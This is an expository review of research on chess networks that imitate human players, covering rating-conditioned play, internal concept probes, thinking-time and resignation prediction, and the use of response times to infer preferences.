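If a model copies a group faithfully by sampling moves, it should play about as well as the group does on average. Allie does so at low ratings. Zhang and colleagues put several versions of Allie on Lichess, along with Maia, for 7,483 blitz games against 2,412 people. The version without search sampled its moves and took the opponent's rating as its own. Against players rated around 1100, it performed at 1134, while Maia performed at 1251.

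Against players rated around 2500, the same version of Allie performed at a rating of 2136, more than 350 points below them, even though it had learned from players at their level. It scored 11.1% against opponents rated above 2400. Maia, whose networks only go up to a rating of 1900, did about as badly.

Some of the shortfall comes from sampling. Zhang and colleagues also ran a version that always imitated 2500-rated players and always took the most probable move. It performed at 2260 against opponents rated 2500, which was 124 points better than sampling but still 240 points below the players it imitated. Taking the most probable move works like a vote that removes players' individual slips, so a faithful copy should have risen above 2500, just as the networks trained on weak players rose above 1000. The network's most probable moves therefore also fail to capture something that strong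 players do.

The difference may well come from calculation. A strong player in a difficult position works through the possible replies, whereas the network does the same amount of computation for every move. Zhang and colleagues note that the versions without search lose pieces in ways that strong players do not. Adding a search that takes longer where people would think longer brought Allie's rating to 2528.

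Carlson's move-prediction system, Matilda, can also give its small additional network Stockfish's evaluations of Maia-3's 16 most likely moves. Adding these evaluations lowered the logarithmic error by 4.3% for players rated 2800 to 2900 and by 21.9% for those above 3000. The improvement was greatest, at 41%, in positions where Maia-3's top move failed tactically and the human avoided it. Below 2800 the gains were around half a percent, but most of those positions came from blitz games for which he had no Stockfish evaluations, so these gains are poor evidence of whether weaker players calculate.

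Engine evaluations would also help to predict the moves of people who were secretly using an engine. This is a serious concern at the top of Lichess, where openly marked bots and accounts flagged for breaking the rules made up at least 76% of Carlson's raw data above 3000. After he removed them, evaluations still improved predictions for 91% of the 105 players left in that band, and it seems unlikely that so many were cheating undetected. Still, an evaluation can show that a move loses, but not whether the player calculated the refutation or recognised the danger at once.

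A second difficulty is that a very small error in a model's move probabilities can ruin its imitation of a strong player. Marcus (2026), in *Spending 10 months building the most human-like chess bot*, imagines a model that puts 95% on the right move and 5% on weird blunders. It would blunder about twice in a 40-move game. Even a 2% chance of a blunder on each move would produce at least one in more than half of such games, since $1 - 0.98^{40} \approx 0.55$. Yet moving 2% of the probability from sensible moves to blunders raises the average of $-\log p$ by only about 0.02, when the typical value for players around 2500 is about 1.1, so training does little to correct the error. The same error hardly affects imitation of players around 1100, because they blunder often anyway.

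Marcus's post shows that matching human moves is only loosely connected to playing at the right strength. On 28,000 blitz positions from September 2026, his own bot, Maia-3 and the 5.6-billion-parameter Allie 2.0 each matched between 57.3% and 57.5% of human moves. He graded them 81, 56 and 48 out of 100, respectively, for playing at the intended strength. He finds Maia-3 too strong at low ratings and Allie 2.0 inaccurate at both ends of the scale. The grades are his own and favour his own product, whereas the accuracy figures give it no lead.

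Move prediction is also an incomplete test, because it uses only positions that people reached, whereas a network playing a game faces positions that its own moves produce. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) describes this problem for networks that copy an engine's search and then play without it. The weaker copy reaches positions that were rare in its training games. Although the paper is about copies of engines, a copy of grandmasters could fail in the same way. After it plays a move that no grandmaster would, fewer of the grandmaster games it learned from are relevant, and it is more likely to make another mistake.

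Strong play doesn't always need search during the game. The network that Monroe and colleagues trained on moves from Leela's search reached a rating of 2374 without searching, and 2466 when it compared the positions after each legal move. These ratings come from a tournament between programs, so they aren't comparable with Allie's 2136. A network can apparently learn much of what calculation provides if the moves it trains on consistently reflect that calculation. Moves from human blitz games reflect some calculation, but also habits, hurried guesses and slips.

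### Imitating a novice without becoming one

In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) investigated whether a network that plays like a beginner lacks the knowledge a beginner lacks, or has that knowledge and plays badly anyway. They tested Maia-2 with the weights and the position fixed, changing only the rating input across 11 settings from below 1100 to 2000 and above. Any difference in the predicted move therefore came from the rating setting.

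They selected positions where that difference was as clear as possible. As the rating rose, Maia-2's top move had to change from a worse move to Stockfish's best move and stay there. Its top move at the lowest rating also had to be a blunder. The Lichess database yielded 1,147,280 such positions. The results may not hold for positions where Maia-2 plays the same move at every rating or switches back and forth between moves.

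Jiao and colleagues then listed 172 concepts that a program can check from the board alone. Of these, 128 concern threats on particular squares, such as whether the player has a piece on e5 with more attackers than defenders. The others include forks, pins, open files and danger to the king. In 93.6% of the positions, the weaker settings mishandled at least one listed concept that the stronger settings dealt with.

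To find out whether Maia-2 represents a concept, researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that take 1,024 numbers from inside the network and predict whether the concept is present on the board. Half the examples contained the concept, so guessing would give 50%. The probes averaged 96.0% accuracy after the first of Maia-2's two transformer blocks and 95.9% after the second, and accuracy was almost the same at every rating setting. A probe trained at the highest setting still reached about 93% at the lowest. So when Maia-2 at its lowest setting leaves a knight to be taken, the network usually still contains the information that the knight is in danger.

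Maia-2's design makes this less surprising. The first part of the network processes the board before the rating enters, and the rating only changes how the two later blocks combine the results. Information about an attacked knight could pass through those blocks. A probe also shows only that the information is available, and the network might never use it to choose a move.

Jiao and colleagues therefore tested whether they could recover better moves from the same internal numbers. They retrained only Maia-2's output layer, which holds 8.2% of its parameters, making a separate version for each of 71 concepts. They trained each version to give the best move, which Maia-2 already found at its highest setting. On new positions, accuracy at ratings below 1200 rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. When they trained the layers only on internal numbers from the highest setting, accuracy below 1200 still reached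 80.0%. An output layer can only reweight what reaches it, so the internal numbers at the weak settings must have contained enough information to find most of these moves.

The jump was so large partly because of how the positions were selected. Jiao and colleagues used only positions that Maia-2 got wrong at its lowest setting, which guaranteed a poor starting score. For each concept, they also kept only positions where the best move dealt with that concept and the weak move did not. A layer for threats to a piece on e5 was therefore trained only on positions where the right move dealt with that threat. When they applied the layers to other concepts, the model performed worse than the original Maia-2 at all but the lowest ratings. The training had recovered many specialised responses rather than a hidden general ability to play well.

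In a separate experiment, Jiao and colleagues tested the concepts without retraining Maia-2. They identified internal features associated with each concept and amplified them while the network chose a move. Accuracy at ratings below 1200 rose from 14.4% to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% when they amplified random features. The probes' accuracy hardly changed. This is better evidence that the concepts can affect Maia-2's choices, though the amplification recovers much less of the difference.

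The experiments support the view that a lower rating setting mainly changes how Maia-2 uses information about the board, at least for these concepts. Jiao and colleagues do not claim that the setting changes nothing else. All 172 concepts describe the current position, and none requires looking several moves ahead. A lower setting might well also weaken whatever Maia-2 has in place of calculation, and these probes would not detect it.

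Training a network to predict a group's moves tends to make it represent threats that many of the players miss. Suppose 70% of novices overlook an attack on their knight and play elsewhere, while 30% see it and move the knight away. To predict the moves of that 30%, the network has to detect the attack. It can then give 70% of the probability to the other moves. Its predictions match the group exactly, but it contains no process that overlooks the attack 70% of the time.

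Maia-2 might still resemble some novices. Many people can point out a fork in a diagram but miss one in their own games. *Playing Dumb* includes no experiments on people, so it can't show whether their errors come from missing knowledge or from failing to use it. It shows that a network can reproduce a beginner's blunder while retaining information that would prevent it. Correctly predicting the blunder is therefore not evidence that the beginner lacked that information, or that the network arrived at the move as the beginner did.

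The difference matters when someone uses the model for more than prediction. A coach might want to know whether pointing out the attacked knight would help. It would help a player who had not noticed the attack, but not one who had noticed it and thought the knight was safe. Both players make the same move, so a model trained to predict that move gets the same score whichever explanation is true.

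## What thinking time adds

The time a player takes can help a coach tell these two cases apart. A player who leaves the knight to be taken after one second has probably overlooked the attack. One who makes the same move after forty seconds is more likely to have seen the attack and misjudged it. Lichess records clock times as well as moves, so a network can learn from both.

An engine uses its clock time to play better. More time lets it search more positions, and its programmers write rules for dividing the time among moves. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, mention rules based on the stage of the game, the complexity of the position or the progress of the search. AlphaZero runs the same number of simulations for every move, according to Zhang and colleagues.

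People pause for more varied reasons. They recapture a piece almost at once, play familiar opening moves from memory, and slow down when they are unsure or the position is hard to calculate. How long they think also depends on the opponent, because both players can think while only one clock runs. *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) analyses this situation mathematically. In its model, a fast move is not always careless, because a player may do best to attack before the opponent has had time to find the defence, even without fully checking that the attack works.

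### Allie's predicted pauses

Allie predicts a single thinking time for each position and is trained to minimise the squared error. Suppose that in some position nine players out of ten move after 2 seconds and the tenth thinks for 20. The prediction with the lowest average squared error is the mean, 3.8 seconds, which is nearly twice as long as most of the players take and less than a fifth as long as the slow one takes.

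Across real games, Allie's predictions have a correlation of 0.697 with human thinking times. A straight-line rule based on the predictions would therefore account for about half of the variation in those times (0.697² ≈ 0.49). But the correlation doesn't show whether the predictions are too close to the average, because it would be the same if every prediction were halved.

Zhang and colleagues found that Allie's predictions rose steadily with the time people took but tended to be too short. They suggest that the model predicts conservatively because people play most blitz moves in under five seconds. A network that minimised squared error perfectly would still be right on average, so its overestimates for quick moves would offset its underestimates for long thinks. Allie's opponents on Lichess did complain that it sometimes paused for a long time when only one move was reasonable.

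### A network that reads the clock

Allie's input includes the time each player starts with but not the time they have left. The input is therefore the same whether a player has four minutes remaining or four seconds. Maia-3 also has no clock input, and its training data exclude the rest of a game once either player drops below 30 seconds.

Dziwniel and Lu gave a network of the Maia-3 type four inputs about time in addition to the 64 squares: the time control, each player's remaining time, and the pace of the last eight half-moves. The network represents remaining time on a logarithmic scale, so the difference between 5 and 10 seconds counts about as much as the difference between 50 and 100.

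The network also predicts thinking time in a different way from Allie. It assigns a probability to each whole number of seconds from 0 to 120, so it can represent nine quick players and one slow one without blending them into an average. The probabilities depend on the move as well. For a move from square $f$ to square $g$, the score for a thinking time of $t$ seconds is

$$b(t) + u_f(t) + w_g(t),$$

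where $b$ describes the position as a whole and the other two terms describe the squares involved. The network can therefore predict a short pause before a recapture and a long one before a dangerous sacrifice in the same position.

In their comparison of networks with and without the clock, Dziwniel and Lu used 23 million parameters for each and trained both on the same games for the same number of steps. The network without the clock received zeros in place of the time information. The results come from about 1.49 million positions in games that neither network had seen:

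| Share of starting time left | Accuracy gain from clock (points) | Human thinking time | Prediction with clock | Prediction without clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50% | 0.58 | 4.5 s | 4.3 s | 5.2 s |
| 20–50% | 0.81 | 4.5 s | 4.3 s | 5.5 s |
| 5–20% | 1.15 | 2.4 s | 2.5 s | 4.2 s |
| Under 5% | 2.45 | 1.2 s | 1.3 s | 3.1 s |

The gain was 0.73 points overall, and more than three times that with under 5% of the time left. This doesn't seem to be due to luck in training, because three more pairs of networks, each trained for a quarter as long, gave average gains of 0.61 points overall and 2.36 in severe time trouble. The overall gain was also larger for stronger players, at 0.91 points for those rated 2100 to 2500 and 0.61 for those rated 1200 to 1500. Dziwniel and Lu suggest that strong players adapt to the clock more systematically.

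Kumar S reports a larger gain for Otter, though with a different network and a different kind of game. Adding time information to a network that already had the move history improved the result by 2.38 points in rapid games, with gains in every rating band.

### Errors under time pressure

People play much worse when they are short of time. In a sample that Dziwniel and Lu scored with Stockfish, average centipawn loss rose from 60 when players had more than half their time left to 136 when they had less than 5%. Moves sampled from the network that was given the clock stayed within a few centipawns of the human average throughout. The network without the clock played worse than people who had plenty of time, and its moves were 14.9 centipawns better than those of people in severe time trouble. This is what one would expect if that network had learned a single policy for relaxed and hurried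 players.

Positions in time trouble are different from other positions, though. Many come from late in the game, for example, and the board alone might make a network more likely to blunder. To rule this out, Dziwniel and Lu kept the positions fixed and changed only the inputs for remaining time and recent pace. The players in these positions really had been short of time. The bottom row gives the result where they had under 5% left, beside the three rates already reported:

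| Player or network | Blunder rate |
|---|---|
| Humans | 11.6% |
| Network with the real clock | 11.4% |
| Network without a clock | 9.5% |
| Network with a clock showing ample time | 9.0% |

The drop from 11.4% to 9.0% must come from the changed inputs, because the board and the network's weights were the same. In a separate sample of positions, the blunder rate rose gradually from 5.2% with a full clock to 8.8% with 2% of the time left.

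Extra time might not reduce people's blunders by the same amount. Players who run short of time may be slower by habit, or may have found the game harder. A low clock reading therefore gives the network information about the player as well as the time pressure. Changing the reading shows how the network uses this information, but measuring the effect on people would require giving similar players different amounts of time in the same position.

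Dziwniel and Lu also trained a 79-million-parameter version and compared it with Maia-3. Under Maia-3's test conditions, which exclude time trouble, the new network led by only 0.42 points, but in severe time trouble it led by 4.92. Maia-3 was trained on different games, so the clock may not explain the whole gap. But when they replaced the remaining times and recent pace with those from a random position in another game with the same time control, the lead fell by 4.3 points.

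### How well the network predicts pauses

The 23-million-parameter network's predictions of thinking time were off by 2.33 seconds on average with the clock and 3.45 seconds without it. Some of this difference has little to do with time pressure, because the network without the clock also lacked the time control and so could not distinguish a one-minute game from a ten-minute game. Dziwniel and Lu trained on roughly equal numbers of positions from bullet, blitz and rapid games, but only 13% of the test positions came from rapid games. This mismatch probably helps explain why the network predicted pauses that were too long in every row of the earlier table.

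The error of 2.33 seconds also depends on knowing which move the person played. That is reasonable for a bot, which can choose its move first and then decide how long to wait, but someone forecasting a human's pause wouldn't know the move. When Dziwniel and Lu averaged the predictions over all legal moves, weighted by the probability the network gave each one, the error rose only slightly, to 2.43 seconds. Removing the move terms altogether raised it to 3.75 seconds, but this probably exaggerates their importance, because the remaining term had been trained to work in combination with them.

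The researchers have not tested the network against human opponents. It might match average thinking times closely and still seem artificial because of a few badly timed pauses. Unlike the accuracy gain, the results on blunders and thinking time come from only one training run for each network. Lichess records time in whole seconds, which is coarse when players move every 1.2 seconds.

### When thinking is worth the time

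A network can predict pauses without showing why people make them. People may think longer when thinking is more likely to improve their choice. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) defines the value of computation as how much thinking is expected to increase the values of the available actions. A sensible player would keep thinking only while this benefit exceeded the value of the time used.

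Russek and colleagues estimated the benefit by running Stockfish twice on each position, once to depth 1 and once to depth 15. The shallow search stands for a player's first impression and the deep search for the result of careful thought. If $m_1$ and $m_{15}$ are the moves they select, and $U_{15}$ is the deep evaluation converted into a probability of winning, the benefit is

$$\Delta U = U_{15}(m_{15}) - U_{15}(m_1).$$

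In the invented position, where moves A, B and C were worth 0.80, 0.74 and 0.30, thinking adds 0.06 for a player whose first impression favours B, 0.50 for one drawn to the blunder C, and nothing for one who already prefers A.

Russek and colleagues compared this measure with thinking times for 519 million moves from about 12.5 million Lichess games. Under all eleven time controls, players thought longer when the benefit was greater. In one-minute games, the average thinking time was about 0.67 seconds longer when $\Delta U$ was 0.4 than when it was 0. In ten-minute games it was about 6.7 seconds longer. Both differences are about 1.1% of the starting time. Thinking time rose more slowly at higher values of $\Delta U$.

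With so many moves, even a trivial relationship would be statistically significant, so the size of the effect is more informative. The effect is substantial in the averages, but an average over millions of moves does little to explain why a particular player paused in a particular position. Russek and colleagues intend Stockfish to capture the effects of thinking in aggregate rather than in any single position.

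The link between the benefit of thinking and the time spent on it was somewhat stronger for higher-rated players. This could have been an artefact of using Stockfish for the first impression, since even a depth-1 search may resemble a strong player's instincts more than a weak player's. Russek and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis, replacing the shallow search with a network trained to imitate weaker players, and the pattern remained.

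$\Delta U$ is hard to defend as an account of what players respond to, because nobody can know how much thinking will help before doing it. Russek and colleagues therefore calculate an expected benefit. They treat the true value of each of five candidate moves as uncertain, centred on the shallow evaluation, and work out how much a player would gain on average by resolving the uncertainty. The expected benefit predicted thinking times better than $\Delta U$ did. Players took longer when it was higher, even if the deep search confirmed their first choice and thinking had brought no benefit.

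The calculation still uses some hindsight, because the deep search determines how uncertain each value is. Real players would need some other way to recognise that a position deserves thought. The interpretation of results in *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020) assumes that chess experts quickly sense which positions are critical.

Russek and colleagues also measured how much losing time lowers a player's chance of winning, by comparing how often players won from similar positions with different amounts of time left. Losing ten seconds lowers that chance much more for a player with fifteen seconds left than for one with five minutes. Like human players, a policy that weighed this loss against the benefit of thinking thought for longer as $\Delta U$ rose, though by smaller and smaller amounts, and paused for longer in longer games.

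The policy matched people less well within a single time control. It speeds up as the clock runs down, but people were slowest when they had an intermediate amount of time left. Players also thought for different lengths of time in different time controls, even when the time left, their winning chances and the benefit from thinking were the same. Russek and colleagues suggest that people may remember a typical pace for each time control and reuse it. If so, habit plays a large part in how long they think.

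### Strength of preference

Outside chess, researchers often use decision times to estimate how strongly someone prefers one option to another. They usually use the drift-diffusion model, which describes a choice between two options, X and Y, as a gradual build-up of evidence. The evidence starts at zero and drifts towards X at an average rate $v$, with random noise whose variance grows by one per unit of time. The person chooses X if the evidence reaches an upper barrier at $a$ first, and Y if it reaches a lower barrier at $-a$ first. A stronger preference for X means a larger $v$, and greater caution means a larger $a$.

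The probability of choosing X is

$$P(X) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2av}}.$$

If $v$ is the difference in value between the options, this is the Boltzmann model with $\beta = 2a$. The Boltzmann model alone uses $\beta$ only to describe how closely choices follow value, but here $\beta$ can also be interpreted as a measure of how much evidence a person waits for before choosing.

To bring in time, let $C$ be 1 if the person chooses X and −1 if they choose Y, and let $T$ be the time taken. The noise averages out to zero, so the evidence at the moment of choice has an average of $v\,\mathbb{E}[T]$. But the evidence at that moment is always $a$ or $-a$, so its average is also $a\,\mathbb{E}[C]$. Setting the two equal gives

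$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[C]}{\mathbb{E}[T]} = \frac{v}{a}.$$

The choice formula implies that $\mathbb{E}[C] = \tanh(av)$, and the mean time is therefore $(a/v)\tanh(av)$. Some values show how choices and times complement each other:

| Drift $v$ | Barrier $a$ | Chooses X | Mean signed choice | Mean time | Choice divided by time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 73.1% | 0.462 | 0.924 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 98.2% | 0.964 | 0.482 | 2 |
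| 4 | 1 | 99.97% | 0.999 | 0.250 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 98.2% | 0.964 | 1.928 | 0.5 |

Doubling the drift from 2 to 4 barely changes the choices. Over twenty questions, both people would probably choose X every time, and an observer who saw only their answers couldn't tell whose preference was stronger. But the person with the higher drift would answer in about half the time.

The person in the last row has half the drift of the person in the second row but is more cautious. They choose X equally often, because the choice probability depends only on the product $av$, but the more cautious person takes four times as long. With enough data, an observer can recover both of that person's parameters. The choices give $av = 2$, and the thinking times then give $v/a = 0.5$. Multiplying these gives $v^2 = 1$, so $v = 1$ and $a = 2$.

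### Learning preferences from response times

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, used both choices and decision times to find a person's favourite option when questioning time is limited. Their method repeatedly asks which of two options the person prefers, coding the choice as +1 for one option and −1 for the other. For each pair, it divides the average choice by the average decision time, then fits a linear model that relates these ratios to the options' features. It drops the options that seem least attractive and keeps asking until one remains.

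Li and colleagues tested the method on three datasets of human choices and response times. It consistently picked the wrong option less often than methods that used choices alone. However, no people answered the method's questions; the researchers generated the answers from a drift-diffusion model fitted to each participant's data. The experiment therefore shows how much response times can help if people behave as the model assumes, with realistic parameter values, but it can't test that assumption.

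*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) considers a group of anonymous people with different preferences. Suppose that 70% of them slightly prefer X, with $v = 0.5$, and 30% strongly prefer Y, with $v = -2$. The average preference is $0.7 \times 0.5 - 0.3 \times 2 = -0.25$, which favours Y. But if everyone has a barrier of 1, about 52% of the group's choices will be for X.

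Echenique and colleagues correct this by weighting each person's choice by its speed, so that fast choices count for much more than slow ones. They derive the exact weights that make the average equal to the group's mean preference. Dividing the group's average choice by its average time wouldn't work, because the result always has the same sign as the average choice. Their method works even if each person makes only one choice, as long as everyone has the same barrier. They estimate the barrier from the response times, mainly the fastest ones.

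Their test on real data used 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. They estimated each person's preferences separately from that person's choices, averaged the results, and then tried to recover the average from a pooled, anonymous sample. On a scale where 1 means the estimate weighs money against delay in exactly the right proportion, choices alone came close, levelling off at about 0.993 to 0.994. Adding response times raised this to 0.998 with 5,000 choices.

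Echenique and colleagues are interested in the comparisons people make between language models' answers, which developers use as training data. Standard datasets of these comparisons don't include response times. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) gives a related theoretical result for systems that must infer a new type of person's preferences from a few examples. Choices alone are not always enough to infer those preferences, but adding response times can solve the problem if people follow a drift-diffusion model.

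### Why a slow choice is ambiguous

All these methods treat a slow choice as a sign of weak preference. Evidence from chess partly supports this. *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025) compares thinking times in blitz games with the evaluation gap between the best move and its alternatives. Players rated 2000 or more thought longest when the gap was very small, about 10 centipawns.

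The drift-diffusion model, however, predicts the longest times at a gap of zero. The value of computation may explain the difference, since a player with two equally good moves gains nothing by working out which is better. But the peak was broad, and an engine's evaluation gap may not match the difference a player perceives, so the evidence against the drift-diffusion prediction is weak.

Difficulty can also slow people down when an engine rates the two sides as equal. *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (2026) examines such positions where one side tends to do better in human games. Players took 67% longer to move when they had the side that tends to do worse. Slow play was still linked to poor results after adjustment for each player's usual pace, so the link didn't arise simply because slow players reached the harder positions.

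Both players may badly want to win and still pause for a long time in such a position because they find it hard to see how, so a long pause doesn't mean that a player cares little about the outcome. A drift-diffusion model can fit their thinking times, but its drift then measures how easily they can tell the moves apart rather than the strength of their preference.

Some pauses have nothing to do with the choice. If someone chooses X ten times in a row, taking half a second nine times and ten seconds once because the phone rang, the interruption raises the average time from 0.5 to 1.45 seconds. The ratio of choice to time falls from 2 to 0.69, so a strong preference looks fairly weak. Li and colleagues recognise this problem for people who answer questions online, where attention varies, and suggest using eye tracking to identify unreliable response times.

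## Resignation: an action the winning objective cannot explain

A player in a bad position can resign instead of spending more time on it. Of the 3.8 million Lichess games from October 2022 that Siu and Istead analysed, 34.9% ended in resignation, 33.9% when a player ran out of time and 27.9% in checkmate. Their sample leaves out games of fewer than 32 half-moves unless they ended in checkmate or a forced draw, so it misses the earliest resignations.

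### Why resigning never improves the result

Let a win score 1, a draw one half and a loss 0, and let $q$ be the average score from playing on. Resigning scores 0 and no game can score less, so $q \ge 0$ and resigning is never better than playing on. The two are equal only if the loss is certain. A loss is seldom certain in online chess, because the opponent may blunder, run out of time or draw the game by stalemating the losing side.

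A player who wants only the best result from the game therefore has no reason to resign. A player who resigns must care about something else, such as time, effort or courtesy, or must treat a tiny chance of a better result as zero.

The Boltzmann model does little to explain resignation. If resigning is one more action with a value of 0, no legal move has a lower value, so for any positive $\beta$ every legal move is at least as likely as resigning. In a position with 30 legal moves, the probability of resigning therefore can't exceed 1/31, or about 3%. The model would still produce some resignations, because in a lost position every move is worth almost nothing and the choice becomes nearly random.

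### How Allie resigns

Resignation is a token in Allie's vocabulary of moves, so Allie learns when people resign the same way it learns which moves they play.

Zhang and colleagues count Allie as resigning when it gives the resignation token a higher probability than any legal move and predicts a result below −0.9 for its own side. Their scale runs from −1 to 1, so −0.9 means an average score of 0.05 if a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. By this rule, Allie resigned in 86.4% of positions where the human player resigned and in 0.1% of those where the human played on. So in most positions where people resigned, Allie gave resigning a higher probability than any single move, which the Boltzmann model cannot do if it values only the result.

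The condition on the predicted result presumably stops Allie from resigning in reasonable positions. People sometimes resign in such positions, perhaps because they have to leave, so the rule makes Allie's resignations a little more sensible than those of the players it imitates.

Opponents on Lichess disagreed about how well Allie timed its resignations. After playing the version without search, one player rated 1640 wrote that it "resigned at the exact time a human would". Another, rated 1940, had never got it to resign, and a third, rated 2038, expected a resignation that didn't come.

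If Allie followed the same rule in these games and resigned only when resignation was the most likely option, that could explain some of the complaints. Suppose that at each of five successive moves, 30% of players would resign and 35% would choose one particular move. If each decision were independent, 83% of players would have resigned by the fifth move, but Allie would still be playing.

### Predicting a rare event

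Dziwniel and Lu's resignation predictions look much worse than Allie's. Their network with clock information predicted 44.9% of real resignations (its recall), compared with 86.4% for Allie. Of the resignations it predicted, 29.2% were real (its precision). Zhang and colleagues do not report precision for Allie.

Precision depends heavily on the base rate, or how common the event is. Dziwniel and Lu's test set contained 7,476 resignations, about 0.5% of all positions. A program that never predicted a resignation would be right about 99.5% of the time, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a program predicts resignations. Because players continue in nearly every position, even a small false positive rate produces many false alarms.

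The table applies each set of results to 100,000 positions with 500 resignations. For Allie, this requires assuming that the reported rates would hold at this base rate.

| | Resignations predicted | Resignations missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never predict resignation | 0 | 500 | 0 | – |
| Allie | 432 | 68 | 100 | 81% |
| Dziwniel and Lu, with clock | 225 | 275 | 544 | 29% |
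| Dziwniel and Lu, without clock | 249 | 251 | 1,026 | 20% |

The network with the clock wrongly predicts a resignation in only about 0.5% of the positions where people played on, but these wrong predictions outnumber its correct ones by more than two to one. It also makes more errors in total than a program that never predicts a resignation. Rounding alone makes Allie's precision uncertain. A reported rate of 0.1% could be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.15%, which would put precision between 74% and 90%.

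Clock information nearly halved the false alarms, but the network also missed a few more resignations. This may be because people play on in lost positions when the opponent is about to run out of time, and a network without the clock can't distinguish these positions from ordinary lost ones. Each network was trained only once, so some of the difference may be chance.

### Why the scores are hard to compare

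Dziwniel and Lu made each resignation count 20 times as much as each decision to play on when training this part of the network. Such weighting is common for rare events, but it changes what the network's output means. If players resign in a position with probability $p$, the output that minimises the weighted loss is

$$r = \frac{20p}{20p + (1-p)}.$$

When $p$ is 1/21, or about 4.8%, $r$ is 0.5. With the usual cut-off of one half, the network would therefore predict resignation even where about 95% of players would continue. This training would be expected to produce many false alarms even if the network had learned well. To predict resignation, Allie has to rate it above every legal move, which normally requires a much higher probability.

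A stricter rule should also miss more resignations, but Allie missed far fewer, so the weighting can't be the whole explanation. The test positions also differ. Allie's came only from blitz games without time trouble, while Dziwniel and Lu's included other time controls and time scrambles, where the decision to resign may depend on a few seconds. Allie is also about 15 times larger, and it learns to predict resignation like any other move, whereas Dziwniel and Lu gave their resignation loss a tenth of the weight of their move loss. Determining which model predicts resignations better would require testing both on the same games at several cut-offs.

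Siu and Istead trained a version of their prompt-controlled model, UniMaia-Aux, to predict how a game will end, including by resignation. This differs from predicting whether a player will resign now. A forecast on move 15 that the game will end in resignation can be correct even if neither player is thinking of resigning yet. About 35% of games end in resignation, but a player resigns in only 0.5% of positions.

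They measure success with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

Dziwniel and Lu's network that uses the clock has an F1 of 0.354 for resignations. UniMaia-Aux scored 0.728 on Lichess games and Allie 0.641, but these scores can't be compared with 0.354 because they are weighted averages of the F1 scores for the different answers, which also include correct predictions that a game would not end in resignation.

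In over-the-board games, UniMaia-Aux scored 0.664 and Allie scored 0.093. This may be because online blitz players resign differently from players in slower tournament games. But Zhang and colleagues trained Allie to predict the next action rather than how the game would end, and UniMaia-Aux had clock information when it was available. These differences in the task may explain as much of the gap as differences between the players.

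### Engines that resign to save computation

Some engines resign too, but for a reason their programmers supply. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's self-taught Go program, resigned training games when its estimated values for the position and for its best move both fell below a threshold. The network's objective gave it no reason to resign, but resigning lost games saved computation that DeepMind could use for other training games.

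To measure how often AlphaGo Zero resigned games it could have won, DeepMind disabled resignation in 10% of the training games and played them to the end. It then set the resignation threshold automatically to keep the rate of these false positives below 5%. For Allie, a false positive is instead a resignation in a position where the human player chose to play on. Allie could therefore resign a game it would have won and still be correct by this standard, if the human player had resigned there.

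Researchers can't use the same method to measure how many points people lose by resigning, because the recorded games end when they resign. Suppose 80% of players resign in a certain kind of position, scoring 0, and the other 20% play on and score 0.05 on average. The average recorded score is then 0.01. Allie learns to predict results from such records, so its prediction would be close to 0.01, even though those who played on averaged 0.05. Those players may also have had better chances than the ones who resigned, for instance because their opponents were short of time, so 0.05 could overestimate what the others would have scored by playing on.

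### What a resignation implies about the value of time

Suppose we know that a player resigned when playing on would have taken ten minutes and saved 0.02 points on average, equivalent to a 2% chance of winning and a 98% chance of losing. If the player judged those chances correctly and cared only about points and time, ten minutes must be worth more than 0.02 points to them, or more than 0.002 points per minute.

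More generally, let $c$ be the value of a minute to the player, $u$ the value of a point and $T$ the number of minutes that playing on would take. The player resigns when $cT > uq$, so a resignation implies

$$\frac{c}{u} > \frac{q}{T} = \frac{0.02}{10} = 0.002.$$

This sets a lower limit on the ratio of $c$ to $u$, but not on either value separately. Someone with a busy evening and someone who hardly cares about chess could have the same ratio, and doubling both $c$ and $u$ would not change a player's decisions. If the same player later chose to spend ten minutes on a position where playing on would save 0.10 points, a minute would be worth at most 0.01 points to them. Further decisions could narrow the range for the ratio, but could not separate $c$ from $u$.

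The player might even be trying to collect as many points as possible over the evening. If a new game also takes ten minutes and brings half a point on average, starting it is a much better use of the time than playing on for 0.02 points in the old one. The argument that resigning can't improve the result therefore applies only to a single game.

This reason for resigning would not apply to a player who wanted only a higher rating. If the rating is accurate, a new game leaves it unchanged on average, because the rating system already accounts for the expected score. Saving 0.02 points in the current game would raise the rating slightly.

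The conclusion about time is weaker if players resign out of courtesy. A player who thinks it rude to continue in a lost position might resign even if the remaining moves would take ten seconds, so the resignation would not show how much they value their time. Other players enjoy a difficult defence and may be glad of another ten minutes at the board.

The player may also have misjudged the position. The decision depends on how much the player thinks playing on would save, not on the true value of $q$:

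| Player | Value of ten minutes, in points | Points the player expects to save | Choice | Choice if the player knew the true 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy | 0.05 | 0.02 | Resigns | Resigns |
| Patient but pessimistic | 0.005 | 0.001 | Resigns | Plays on |
| Patient and accurate | 0.005 | 0.02 | Plays on | Plays on |

The busy player and the pessimistic player leave the same record. An observer who assumed that both had judged their chances correctly would conclude that a minute was worth more than 0.002 points to each of them. But a minute is worth only 0.0005 points to the pessimistic player, so resigning was a mistake by that player's own standards. Asking players to estimate their chances just before they resign would help tell the two apart, but Lichess records contain no such estimates.

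## Adding search while staying close to human play

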